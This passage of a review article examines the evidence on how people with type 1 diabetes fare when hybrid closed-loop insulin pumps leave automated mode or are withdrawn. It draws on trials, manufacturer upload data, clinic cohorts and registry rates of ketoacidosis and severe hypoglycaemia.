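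Dropouts can also make the results look better. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 study of the 780G, recruited 11 people and analysed the nine who finished. One of the two who left had problems with the sensor, so the analysis excluded someone whose automation was probably among the least reliable. In the trial by Jendle and colleagues, six of the 12 people who withdrew from the automated group gave burden as the reason.

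Taking part in a trial can improve glucose even without automation, and a single-arm trial cannot separate this effect from that of automation. The trial by Jendle and colleagues had a control group. Among participants who started above 8%, HbA1c fell by 1.4 points in the automated group and by 0.6 points in the control group, who continued injecting. Without the control group, the whole 1.4-point fall would have looked like the effect of the pump. Some of the fall in the control group may be regression to the mean, because people who enrol when their HbA1c is unusually high tend to have a lower result next time, regardless of treatment.

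These trials counted exits but did not report hour by hour what followed them, which is the largest gap in their evidence on handbacks. The children's 670G trial recorded 76 episodes of severe high glucose during the automated phase, but the paper does not link them to exits. Such a link would be hard to interpret anyway, because high glucose was a leading cause of exits on that pump. Jendle and colleagues report one case of ketoacidosis in the automated group but do not say whether the pump was in automated mode at the time.

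No participant in the 780G trial had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, which sets a limit on how dangerous exits could be. The trial covered 14,134 days of use, or about 2,400 exits at 1.2 a week, some 600 of them at night. If exits are treated as independent, the rule of three for zero events means the true risk of either emergency could still be as high as one in 800 exits. At 62 exits a year, that would be nearly eight emergencies per 100 person-years, which would be a worrying rate.

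## Everyday use: device uploads and clinic follow-up

Trials count exits from automated mode among selected volunteers monitored by a study team. Evidence on ordinary use comes from device uploads and clinic follow-up. Pumps and phones upload their logs to the manufacturers, which provides figures for tens of thousands of people at a time but misses many who stop using the system. Diabetes clinics follow far fewer people, often under a hundred, but they usually know who gave up automated mode and why.

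### Device uploads

Medtronic's first large upload dataset for the 780G covers 4,120 people in nine countries between August 2020 and March 2021. According to *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, they spent 94.1% of their time in automated mode and had 0.9 exits a week. Users started just over half of these exits. The exit rate was slightly below the 1.2 a week that Carlson and colleagues counted in the pivotal trial. The analysis does not include reasons for the exits.

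Later datasets are much larger. Cordero, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, analysed uploads from 36,303 people whose sensor needed no routine calibration. Adults and children both averaged more than 90% of the time in automated mode. Finger-prick tests fell to about one a day, from more than three with the older sensor. The published exit rate of 0.1 a day is too coarse to confirm that exits also fell, because before rounding it could have been anywhere from 0.35 to 1.05 a week.

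Choudhary, Arrieta and colleagues (2024), in *Celebrating the Data from 100,000 Real-World Users of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, extended the analysis to 101,629 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, a review article, gives their time in automated mode as 90%. If the definitions match, time outside automated mode rose from about 10 hours a week among the first 4,120 users to about 17 hours in the larger group. The earliest buyers of a new pump are probably keener on it than later buyers, which may explain the rise.

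Figures for other current systems are similar. *Real-World Evidence of Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Use* (2024) covers 69,902 American users up to July 2023, and Insulet's *Omnipod® 5 Real‑World Evidence* reports that they spent 93.7% of their time in automated mode, which presumably includes time in the limited state. In *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, Boughton found a median of 95.7% among 35,714 people in 2024. The median was above 90% among 40,320 Americans who used Tandem's Control-IQ+ in spring 2025.

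Loop, the open-source app, has no manufacturer, so its best evidence comes from volunteers who share their data. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users for six months. Among the 481 who were still sending data at the end, Loop was adjusting the basal rate for a median of at least 83% of the time. The rest of the time, the user might have switched automation off, a component might have failed, or Loop might have been working normally and left the scheduled rate alone because glucose was already on target. The records look the same in all three cases, so the true share of automated time is almost certainly higher than 83%, and nobody can use the records to count exits from automation.

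| System | People | Time in automated mode | Minimum data for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780G, first users | 4,120 | 94.1% (mean) | 10 days of sensor data |
| 780G, newer sensor | 36,303 | Over 90% (mean) | 10 days of sensor data |
| 780G, three years of uploads | 101,629 | 90% | 10 days of sensor data |
| Omnipod 5 | 69,902 | 93.7% | 90 days of data, with at least 220 readings on 75% of days |
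| CamAPS FX | 35,714 | 95.7% (median) | 60 days of sensor data and at least 30% of time in automated mode |
| Control-IQ+ | 40,320 | Over 90% (median) | 30 days of use, and 14 days of sensor data with 70% of readings present |
| Loop | 481 | At least 83% (median) | 14 days of sensor data and some record of Loop use |

### How long an exit lasts

None of these datasets gives the length of an exit, but the first 780G dataset allows a rough estimate. The 94.1% figure counts only time at the pump's three ordinary glucose targets. Users spent another 1.7% of the time at a temporary target of 150 mg/dL, with the algorithm still in control, which leaves 4.2% in manual mode.

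4.2% of 168 hours = about 7 hours a week in manual mode

7 hours ÷ 0.9 exits a week = nearly 8 hours per exit

That is close to the pivotal trial's estimate of seven hours, so exits on the 780G seem no shorter in everyday use than in a trial.

Dividing one average by another is crude, because a few very long exits can account for most of the total. The data suggest that this happened. Time in manual mode averaged 4.2%, with a standard deviation across users of 8.8 percentage points, so most users must have been close to zero and a minority far above it. If, for example, 10% of users spent 30% of the week in manual mode and the rest spent 1.3%, the average would be 4.2% and the standard deviation 8.6 points, close to the published figures. If everyone in that example had 0.9 exits a week, each exit would last about two and a half hours in the larger group and more than two days in the smaller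 one.

The typical exit may be much shorter than eight hours, because a few people who leave automation off for days could account for most of the manual time. Their situation is closer to a temporary discontinuation than to an emergency at 3 a.m. Medtronic could settle this by publishing the distribution of exit lengths.

Time in manual mode also leaves out some of the time when the pump was not adjusting insulin to glucose. Sensors supplied readings 92.2% of the time in this dataset, which leaves 13 hours a week without them, assuming that the percentages for sensor readings and manual mode both refer to the whole week. Even if all the time in manual mode fell within those 13 hours, the pump would have spent the other six nominally in automated mode with no reading to act on. The 780G's fallback rules would produce that result, because the pump delivers insulin at a fixed rate for some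 hours before it exits automated mode, and Medtronic counts those hours as automated.

### Who the uploads leave out

In the nine countries, 6,710 people uploaded 780G data during the study period. Of these, 1,383 did not consent to the use of their data and 1,207 had fewer than ten days of sensor readings, so the analysis covers the remaining 61%. It also excludes everyone who never uploaded. Privacy rules required anonymous data, and the researchers could not tell how many people had stopped using the pump. Users who switched automation off but kept wearing the sensor would still be recorded as spending time in manual mode, but those who also gave up the sensor would drop out of the data.

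A larger dataset reduces random error but not selection bias, contrary to what the researchers argue. A rule that excludes people with patchy sensor data does so whether the group has 4,000 people or 100,000. Their 670G comparison illustrates the problem. Uploads from 14,899 people on the 670G showed an average time in range of 72.0%, while clinics that followed their own 670G patients generally found lower figures, especially in young people.

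Omnipod 5 sends its data to Insulet automatically, without users having to upload it. Insulet's *Real-World Evidence of Omnipod® 5 Shows Glycemic Outcomes That Indicate Effective Use* presents this as a safeguard against selection bias, and it is an advantage, because the starting dataset included every American user. But the inclusion rules then excluded anyone who lost more than 68 of the day's 288 readings, or about five and a half hours of data, on more than a quarter of days. This removed many of the people who matter most for a study of handbacks, since people with such frequent gaps probably spend the most time in a fallback state.

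The requirement for 90 days of data also removes everyone who gave up within three months. Insulet acknowledges this limitation, which could be large, because most of the people who abandoned the 670G in the best-documented clinic cohort did so in that period. The CamAPS FX analysis goes further by requiring at least 30% of time in automated mode. This excludes anyone who had largely stopped, so the median of 95.7% describes people who had chosen to keep using the system.

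Device makers hold most of the raw logs, and their employees do much of the analysis. Six of the eight people who wrote up the first 780G dataset worked for Medtronic, and Tandem employees did the Control-IQ+ analysis. Choudhary and colleagues offer their data on reasonable request rather than openly, so an outside group could ask for a count of exits from automation by length and time of day. MiniMed advises caution in applying the results from 101,629 users to new patients.

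Lum and colleagues were more independent of a manufacturer, but Tidepool, which collected the Loop data, planned to use the study to support FDA clearance of its own version of the app. Of the 799 people who enrolled, 241 did not qualify, nearly all because they had sent too little data or none. The remaining participants were unusually well off and had unusually well-controlled glucose: 70% of those who reported household income had at least $100,000 a year, and the group's average HbA1c was already 6.8% before they started.

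### People who stop using automated mode

Clinics can count discontinuation better because they can ask the people who stopped. Stanford researchers followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018. At least 22 (28%) had stopped using automated mode by three months, and 26 (33%) had stopped at 12 months. Sixteen of those 26 (62%) cited sensor problems. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

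Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital found a lower discontinuation rate with the same pump. According to an Endocrine Society summary, they prescribed it to 83 patients aged 6 to 25 who had asked for it and already had experience with pumps and sensors. Sixteen (19%) stopped within months, mainly because of the calibrations and the forced exits from automated mode. The rest spent 10% to 90% of their time in automated mode. A patient at 10% is not counted as having stopped but uses the pump in much the same way as one who has.

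A larger American study, reported by the medical news site the limbic, followed 276 children and adults on the 670G. Twenty per cent stopped within a year and another 9% used automated mode only intermittently. Two-thirds of those who stopped were under 26.

At Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, average time in automated mode fell even though most families kept using the system. Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, report that ten of 71 children (14%) gave up the 670G, six of them within six months. In the 52 children with enough sensor data to analyse, time in automated mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six. HbA1c improved from 7.6% to 7.2% at three months and was back at 7.6% at six, though fewer children had a test by then because the pandemic had reduced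 clinic visits. When the hospital asked families what they liked least, the two most common answers were frequent exits from automated mode and parents no longer being able to follow glucose remotely, each chosen by 12 of the 38 who replied. Ten chose alarms that disrupted sleep.

Vijayanand and colleagues also describe a risk at handback from the mealtime setting. Young people in automated mode generally need this setting to be about 15% stronger than in manual mode. If it isn't changed back after an exit from automated mode, each meal dose will be slightly too large. For a meal that needs 4 units in manual mode, the pump would suggest 4.6. In someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would lower it by about 24 mg/dL, and the algorithm would no longer reduce basal insulin in response.

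Fewer people stopped in cohorts using current systems. In *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, a 2026 study of Omnipod 5, nine people stopped within 12 months, roughly 9% of the cohort of about 100 that its published event rates imply. Three preferred another treatment, two stopped because user errors had raised safety concerns, and the other four stopped because of connection problems, a skin reaction, a pregnancy and a move abroad. The study also lists seven cases of user error, such as being in the wrong mode or dosing inappropriately. *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes*, also from 2026, reports that no child stopped within six months.

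Users of open-source systems also seem to keep using them, although missing records leave room for doubt. In *Long-term improvements in glycemia and user-reported outcomes*, Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues found that three of 84 British adults with follow-up data (4%) had stopped after an average of 1.7 years. Another 18 had no follow-up data, and if all of them had stopped, the rate would be 21%. Lum and colleagues' study of Loop has the same uncertainty, as 15 people (3%) said they had stopped and another 62 stopped sending data.

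| Cohort | System | Follow-up | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 79 people | 670G | 12 months | 33% |
| Boston, 83 young people | 670G | Some months | 19% |
| United States, 276 people | 670G | 12 months | 20%, plus 9% intermittent |
| Perth, 71 children | 670G | Up to about two years | 14% |
| *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, about 100 people | Omnipod 5 | 12 months | About 9% |
| Saudi children, about 100 | Control-IQ | 6 months | 0% |
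| UK adults, 84 followed up | Open-source systems | 1.7 years on average | 4% (21% if everyone lost to follow-up had stopped) |
| Lum and colleagues, 558 people | Loop | 6 months | 3% to 14% |

The comparison favours newer systems, and the reasons people gave for leaving the 670G make that plausible, because current systems need few or no calibrations and force fewer exits. But the cohorts differ in age and the support they received, and people who build their own system are unusually committed to it. Some clinic studies cannot measure discontinuation. For example, *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* (Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues, 2026) compared 213 adults at a London hospital trust but took its results only from people who had been on a system for at least three months and had sensor data for more than 70% of the time.

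The evidence on lasting benefit is also better for the 780G than for the 670G. In *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, glucose improvements held for 24 months, whereas the Perth children had lost part of their gain by six months.

### Does more time in automated mode improve glucose?

People who spend more time in automated mode have better glucose levels on average. At Stanford, use of automated mode correlated with HbA1c at every visit. In an American study of 276 people, the best cutoff for predicting who would reach 70% time in range was using automated mode at least 70.6% of the time. This cutoff included 85% of the people who reached that goal and 42% of those who missed it.

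The correlation alone cannot establish that more use brings better results, although this is the usual conclusion and David O'Neal, a Melbourne diabetes specialist, drew it when he commented on that study for the limbic. There are two good reasons to think the correlation overstates the effect.

One is that engaged users do better for other reasons. In the American study, people who met the 70.6% threshold were more likely to wear their sensors consistently and to check their glucose often, and age mattered as well. Among Omnipod 5 users with a target of 110 mg/dL, median time in range was 72.4% for people who took at least four boluses a day and 59.9% for those who took fewer. That is a difference of three hours a day, in a dataset where automated mode was on nearly all the time. Some of it is a direct benefit of dosing for meals, which is part of the treatment, and some probably reflects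 the other things careful users do.

Glucose control can also affect how much people use automated mode. The 670G left automated mode when glucose stayed high, so a week of high glucose reduced a person's time in it. High use and good glucose would therefore have been correlated on that pump even if the algorithm had done nothing useful. Omnipod 5 had a milder version of this rule until its recent software update.

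The 780G does not exit automation because of high glucose, and a missed meal dose does less harm on it. According to Medtronic's *Study showed MiniMed™ 780G system achieved ADA-recommended time-in-range goals* (2026), users with the recommended settings spent 76.3% of the time in range on days when they missed a mealtime bolus. These users may already have had good glucose control, since only some users choose those settings.

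Comparing the same people before and after they turn automation on removes some of these problems. Among 812 users in the first 780G dataset with sensor data from both periods, time in range rose from 63.4% to 75.5%. People who start with high HbA1c also benefit. *Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy in Adults with Type 1 Diabetes in England* (Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues, 2025) followed 420 adults in a health service pilot who started with an HbA1c of at least 8.5%. Their time in range rose from 33.7% to 60.4%, and their HbA1c fell by 1.4 points. The pilot had no control group, but in the trial by Jendle and colleagues, people with similarly high HbA1c who continued injecting improved by 0.6 points. If the English patients would have improved as much while injecting, automation accounts for about 0.8 of their 1.4 points.

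The Perth data allow a rough test of whether automation helps only while it is running. At four weeks, the children were in automated mode 78% of the time, and their time in range was 8.3 points above baseline. If the gain is proportional to use, full-time use would have given 8.3 ÷ 0.78, or about 10.6 points. That predicts gains of 7.3 points at three months, with 69% use, and 6.7 points at six months, with 63% use. The observed gains were 7.8 and 5.5 points. The fit is good for such a simple model, although the uncertainty around the observed six-month gain is wide (1.4 to 9.5 points).

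On that estimate, an increase in use from 60% to 90% would add about three points to time in range, which is worth having but much less than the raw comparisons imply. In the American study, people aged 60 or over used automated mode 85% of the time and had a time in range of 74%, while under-18s used it 71% of the time and had a time in range of 61%. On the Perth estimate, the difference in use would account for only about 1.5 of those 13 points.

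Among people who stay with current systems, time in automated mode explains even less of the variation in time in range, because automated mode use hardly varies. The middle half of Boughton's CamAPS FX users ranged from 92.9% to 97.3% for time in automated mode, but from 61.3% to 77.2% for time in range. If 100% use raises time in range by about 10 points, a difference of four or five points in use accounts for about half a point of that 16-point spread.

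### Glucose before and after an exit

No published study appears to have compared glucose in the hours before and after an exit from automation in any system. This comparison would directly measure how a handback affects glucose.

The closest study looks at episodes of low glucose rather than handovers of control. *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* uses sensor records from 60 adults who spent four weeks on a hybrid system and four on ordinary pump therapy. It aligns every episode below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) by its starting time and examines glucose and insulin delivery before and after. There were 377 episodes with automation and 662 without it. With automation, glucose fell more steeply before an episode, even though the system had already cut insulin, and recovered faster afterwards.

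The same method would suit exits from automated mode, and the data already exist. The first 780G dataset covers 222,073 days, which at 0.9 exits a week comes to about 28,000 exits. These would be easy to line up, but a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Glucose extreme enough to force a 670G out of automated mode would often have come down whatever the pump did next. If a user switches automation off to go running and their glucose drops, the run may be the cause. Each exit would need to be compared with hours when the same person stayed in automated mode, at the same time of day and with similar glucose.

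Exits caused by expired sensors come closest to a natural experiment, because the expiry date has nothing to do with the user's glucose. But sensor readings also stop at expiry and return only after a new sensor has warmed up. On the 780G, automation then stays off until the user does a finger-prick test, so anyone who delays the test spends some time in manual mode with sensor readings. A study could use those periods, along with the finger-prick results in the pump's log, but glucose in the first hours after expiry would remain largely unrecorded.

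## A randomised trial that withdrew automation after six months

A trial that randomly assigns who loses automation can separate the effect of losing it from whatever caused the loss, which is hard to do with device uploads. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) reports such a trial from seven American diabetes centres. All 109 participants had used Control-IQ for six months, and about half were then randomly assigned to a pump whose only automation was pausing insulin when it predicted low glucose.

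Participants agreed to the change in advance and lived with it for three months. The trial is therefore better evidence of how people manage after months of automation than of how they cope when a pump suddenly drops into manual mode at 3 a.m.

### How the trial worked

The participants came from an earlier trial, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and Beck, 2019), which assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automation. Over six months, average time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the control group.

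Of the 112 people on Control-IQ, 109 agreed to continue. The researchers randomly assigned 54 of them to stay on Control-IQ and 55 to switch to Basal-IQ, Tandem's predictive low-glucose suspend system, for 13 weeks. Both groups used the same pump and sensor, so their devices differed only in the algorithm. Participants were 14 to 72 years old, and their average HbA1c was 7.1%, close to the usual treatment target.

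The only clinic visit was at the end of the 13 weeks. After one week and again after two, staff phoned the people who had switched to Basal-IQ, reviewed their device data and changed their treatment where necessary. The people who kept Control-IQ got no calls. All 109 participants finished, so dropouts could not distort the result.

### What happened to glucose

| | Before automation | Last 13 weeks of the first trial | 13 weeks after randomisation |
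|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to Basal-IQ (55 people)** | | | |
| Time in range | 61.8% | 70.0% | 60.4% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| HbA1c | 7.35% | 7.06% | 7.53% |
| **Kept Control-IQ (54 people)** | | | |
| Time in range | 59.1% | 71.1% | 67.6% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 38% | 28% | 31% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
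| HbA1c | 7.48% | 7.05% | 7.18% |

People who switched from Control-IQ lost 9.6 percentage points of time in range, or 2.3 hours a day, slightly more than they had gained while using it. After adjustment for starting level, age and clinic, time in range was 5.9 points higher in the group that kept Control-IQ (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.3), or about 85 minutes a day. That group's HbA1c was 0.34 points lower (0.11 to 0.57).

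Nearly all of the lost time in range went to high glucose. Time below 70 mg/dL differed between the groups by only 0.13 percentage points, or about two minutes a day, and stayed well below its pre-automation level in both. Basal-IQ, which is designed only to prevent low glucose, evidently did so. Total daily insulin did not differ significantly between the groups, so the Basal-IQ group may have been taking a similar amount of insulin at less suitable times.

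Neither group had a case of severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. But 55 people followed for 13 weeks add up to only about 14 person-years, so by the rule of three the true rate of either emergency after the switch could have been as high as 22 per 100 person-years. Three reportable episodes of high glucose with raised ketones occurred, all in the Basal-IQ group. Infusion set failures caused two of them, and the third accompanied a kidney stone. If automation made no difference, all three would fall in the Basal-IQ group about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the switch caused them.

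### The software fault

The group that kept Control-IQ also lost it for a while, when Tandem Diabetes Care suspended it in the trial because of a risk of low glucose. In March 2019 the company announced a rare fault in how the pump handled sensor data under certain conditions, which could distort the glucose forecast. Brown and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that the fault could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours, or give an unneeded bolus when delivery restarted. It had caused no serious harm. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, pointed out that a fault found among 168 people raised the possibility of other rare faults once many more people used the system.

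The suspension lasted about four weeks and affected 50 of the 54 people who had kept Control-IQ. It also affected 33 people still in the first trial, who used open-loop (manual) mode until they could install corrected software at home through a web-based updater. The 50 people in the second trial presumably did the same. If so, the comparison group had less automation for about a month than the people who had switched to Basal-IQ, which still paused insulin before lows.

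The researchers therefore analysed the result with and without the suspended weeks. The intention-to-treat analysis keeps all 13 weeks and gives the difference of 5.9 points. In the per-protocol analysis, which leaves out the suspension, time in range in the Control-IQ group was 69.1% and the difference grew to 7.5 points (5.3 to 9.8). Median time in automated mode was 67% with the suspension included and 88% without it. Most of the remaining gaps came from lost connections between sensor and pump.

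The per-protocol difference of 7.5 points is the better estimate of what working automation added to predictive suspend. Per-protocol results are usually suspect because people who stop a treatment tend to differ from people who stay on it, but that is of little concern here because a software fault took automation away from nearly everyone at once. The gap was 11 points in the earlier trial, whose control group had no automation at all.

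The two analyses also allow a rough estimate of how people did during the suspension. If 50 of the 54 lost Control-IQ for 4 of the 13 weeks, the suspension covered about 28.5% of the group's time. Removing that time raised the average by 1.5 points, so time in range during the suspension was about:

69.1 − (1.5 ÷ 0.285) ≈ 64%

If the suspension averaged three weeks, the figure would be 62%. Either way, people did worse than with automation but a few points better than their starting 59.1%. Any loss of skill should have been most visible in those weeks, before they had time to practise again. However, their pump settings may have improved during the first trial, and they knew that Control-IQ was coming back.

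### Back to the earlier level, or below it?

Withdrawing automation should return people to their earlier glucose levels if it was only doing part of the work, and leave them worse off if they had also lost skill. The Basal-IQ group finished with time in range 1.4 percentage points below where it started and HbA1c 0.18 percentage points above. Both are close to the starting levels, which fits losing the automation's help much better than a large loss of skill.

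A smaller loss of skill remains possible. The main analysis compares the two groups with each other, not the Basal-IQ group with its own results before automation. The published averages allow only a rough test of that change. Assuming that people's results before and after correlated at about 0.7, the 95% interval would run from 5 points worse to 2 points better for time in range, and from no change to 0.4 points worse for HbA1c. Sherr and colleagues consider a five-point loss in time in range clinically meaningful, so the trial cannot rule out a loss that would matter to patients.

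Returning to the old level may also have been too easy a test, because the Basal-IQ group had more help at the end than at the beginning. Its time below 70 mg/dL was about two percentage points lower than before the first trial. If all of that had become time in range, the group would have reached about 64%, but it reached 60.4%. The phone calls in weeks one and two may have hidden some further difficulty, since staff could correct bad settings early in the 13 weeks.

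Other differences between the two periods work in the opposite direction. Participants had nine scheduled visits and calls during the six months of the first trial but far less contact afterwards, and less clinic attention could lower anyone's results. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC vs PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, a conference abstract of the same trial by Brown, Raghinaru and colleagues, reports that time in range also fell in the Control-IQ group, from 72% to 69% once the suspension is excluded. A similar fall in the Basal-IQ group, for reasons unrelated to skill, would account for most of the missing 3.4 points. The original level may also have been higher than usual, because it came from a short period at the start of a trial, when people tend to take more care.

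Part of the benefit did not depend on the user's skill, because nobody can adjust their insulin every few minutes while asleep. In the 2019 trial, the Control-IQ group's time in range exceeded the control group's by 17 percentage points from midnight to 6 a.m. and by 11 points during the rest of the day. About a third of the gain came from those six hours, which are a quarter of the day.

Even a clear return to baseline would be weak evidence about people who rely on automation for longer or more completely. Participants still estimated carbohydrate and dosed for meals throughout the six months. The Basal-IQ group had also had diabetes for a median of 16 years, and six months is a short time to forget habits that old. A teenager who has used automation since soon after diagnosis might have much less practice at managing without it.

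The trial did not test skill directly. Time in range depends on the person, the pump, the sensor and the clinic's settings, and a person whose carbohydrate estimates had become worse could have made up for it by checking the sensor more often. A direct test would have participants estimate the carbohydrate in set meals, or work out doses without the pump's help, before and after automation. It would also be useful to include a group that moved from manual treatment straight to Basal-IQ at the same time. If people coming off Control-IQ did worse than that group, loss of skill would be the most likely reason.

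### Children who lost automation to the same fault

The software fault also interrupted a French trial of Control-IQ in children aged 6 to 12. Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, followed the 60 children in the group that began with automation only in the evening and at night. Fifty of them were already in the trial when the suspension began, and they spent ten weeks on a pump and sensor without automation. In the last month of that period, their time in range averaged 54%. After the trial restarted, time in range rose to 63% with automation in the evening and at night and to 67% when it ran around the clock, and it was still 67% after 72 weeks. HbA1c fell from 7.7% to between 7.2% and 7.3%.

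The return of automation therefore brought a large benefit, as the American results would predict. The study cannot show whether the children had fallen below their original level, because the researchers used the ten weeks without automation as the baseline. They rejected the two weeks before automation as unrepresentative because the children had missed almost no meal doses then. That is reasonable for a study of missed meal doses, but if the children or their parents had become less practised, the baseline would be too low and the benefit of automation would look larger than it was. This risk is probably small, since the trial had started only about four months before the suspension and these children had been without automation during the day.

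The French observation also supports the suspicion that the American baseline of 61.8% was better than participants' ordinary level. If the adults and teenagers made a similar effort during their run-in, a return to 60.4% would mean little or no loss.

### What crossover trials can add

In a crossover trial, one group uses automation first and then has it withdrawn, while the other group starts without it. If automation weakened skill, the first group should do worse without automation than the second group, which had not yet used it.

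*Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* reports a trial of this kind in 29 adults in Cambridge and Graz whose diabetes was already well controlled. Time in range was 76.2% with automation and 65.6% with their usual pump. These averages combine people who used automation first with people who used it second, so they cannot show an after-effect. Splitting the results by order would not help much, because with about 14 people in each order and the spread of results in this trial, the margin of error would be about six points in either direction. That is larger than the loss the American trial could not rule out, so researchers would need to pool several crossover trials.

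The usual precautions in these trials also make an after-effect harder to see. The protocol for *KidsAP02*, a trial in very young children, is *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of closed-loop insulin delivery*. It specifies a gap of one to four weeks between the two 16-week periods and refresher training for families on pumps and sensors before the period without automation. Both steps make the comparison of treatments fairer, but they also give families time and help to recover any lost skill before the measurements start.

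### People who had to give the devices back

Interviews with people leaving another trial suggest a harder return. For *Broadening the debate about post-trial access to medical interventions*, Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues interviewed 24 people in Britain (ten adults, five adolescents and nine parents). They had used an experimental hybrid system for three months and had just returned it because it was not yet licensed. Many said that they had relaxed their routines while using it, had lost skills as a result, and found it difficult to go back. One adult compared using the system to "being on a holiday" from diabetes. One parent had slept through the night for the whole trial and cried when it ended. Some now saw their lives before the trial more negatively than they had at the time.

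The researchers had not planned to study withdrawal, but they widened the interviews after the first participants described distress at returning the system. They noted that the trial's information sheet listed several risks but not this distress.

These accounts are evidence that people felt less able, but they include no measurements of dosing or glucose. The interviews took place within one or two weeks of the end of the trial, and one adult had stopped using the system only the day before. The participants also lost more than the Americans did, because they returned the sensor as well as the algorithm. They went from seeing a glucose reading every few minutes to relying on finger-prick tests, which would be harder even for someone whose skills had not declined. To qualify for the trial, they had needed glucose control that was worse than the target, whereas the Americans had averages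 close to it.

The findings from the interviews and the American trial could both be right, because a bad start may not show up in a 13-week average. If the Basal-IQ group had spent only 50% of the time in range during the first two weeks and 62.3% in the remaining 11, the overall figure would still be 60.4%, and nearly everyone would have recovered within a month. Weekly averages from the trial would show whether this happened.

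### Years after a trial

Follow-up of people who stop for good is even rarer, partly because they tend to disappear from the data, as in the study of Loop by Lum and colleagues. In *Real-world lived experience of older adults with type 1 diabetes*, Kubilay, Trawley and colleagues (2023) traced 28 of the 30 people who had completed an Australian crossover trial of the 670G. They were 70 years old on average and had had diabetes for about 40 years. A median of 650 days after the trial, 23 were still using a hybrid system. Of the five who had stopped, two thought the benefit did not justify the cost. The other three cited poor glucose control, alarms and slow corrections, and difficulty handling the sensor because of osteoarthritis.

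Two of the five said they managed well enough with a pump and finger-prick tests. That agrees with the American result, but people who choose to stop are likely to be those who expect to cope, and the study did not measure their glucose afterwards.

Some of those who stayed on automation had become less prepared to do without it. One person had stopped carrying a pouch with an insulin pen, insulin and a spare vial, and described carrying "less and less" as confidence in the system grew. Another took the pump off for a shower, went out for a meal without it, and had to work out an injection dose by hand. That person still had a pen within reach, but someone without one could not have injected even if they knew the right dose.

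## Registries and pooled trials: rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis

Trials of automated insulin delivery rarely include enough people to compare rates of emergencies. Jendle and colleagues, for example, reported 1.82 cases of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years in the automated group, which probably means a single case among 129 people followed for six months. Registries collect routine records from many clinics, so they cover enough patient-years to compare rates. But patients and doctors choose the treatment, so the people who get automation may differ from those who don't.

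The most informative comparison comes from the Diabetes Prospective Follow-up registry (DPV), which covers clinics in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues (2025) studied 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 who had had type 1 diabetes for more than a year. Between 2021 and 2023, 7,088 used a hybrid closed loop and 6,834 used an open loop, meaning a pump and sensor without automated dosing. Median follow-up was 1.6 years.

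| Cases per 100 patient-years | Hybrid closed loop | Open loop | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 (1.37 to 2.40) |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 5.59 | 6.63 | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.03) |
| Hypoglycaemic coma | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.48 to 0.97) |
| Ketoacidosis, HbA1c of 8.5% or more | 5.25 | 1.53 | 3.43 (1.69 to 6.97) |

Ketoacidosis was more common with automation, by 0.78 cases per 100 patient-years. Hypoglycaemic coma, the most serious form of low glucose, was less common, by 0.29 cases per 100 patient-years. Among 1,000 young people using a closed loop for a year, that would mean about eight more cases of ketoacidosis and three fewer comas. The difference in severe hypoglycaemia as a whole could be due to chance.

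The closed-loop group also had better glucose control. Time in range was 64%, compared with 52% in the open-loop group, a difference of nearly three hours a day. HbA1c differed by a surprisingly small 0.16 percentage points. In the American withdrawal trial, a 5.9-point difference in time in range accompanied a 0.34-point difference in HbA1c, so a 12-point difference would suggest about 0.7. Missing sensor data could explain the mismatch if people with more complete sensor records also had better glucose control. The HbA1c result is the safer guide to how much the whole group benefited.

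### How a failed infusion set causes ketoacidosis

Better average glucose and more ketoacidosis can occur together because ketoacidosis often starts with a failure that the algorithm can't correct. If a cannula slips out of the skin at 11 p.m., the insulin already under the skin wears off over four to six hours. Glucose climbs, and the algorithm doubles delivery from 1 unit an hour to 2. By 3 a.m. the pump has logged 8 units since the failure, but all of it has leaked onto the skin or the bedding. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat for fuel and produces ketones. Pumps can detect a complete blockage from the pressure in the line, but a detached cannula lets insulin flow freely and may not set off an alarm.

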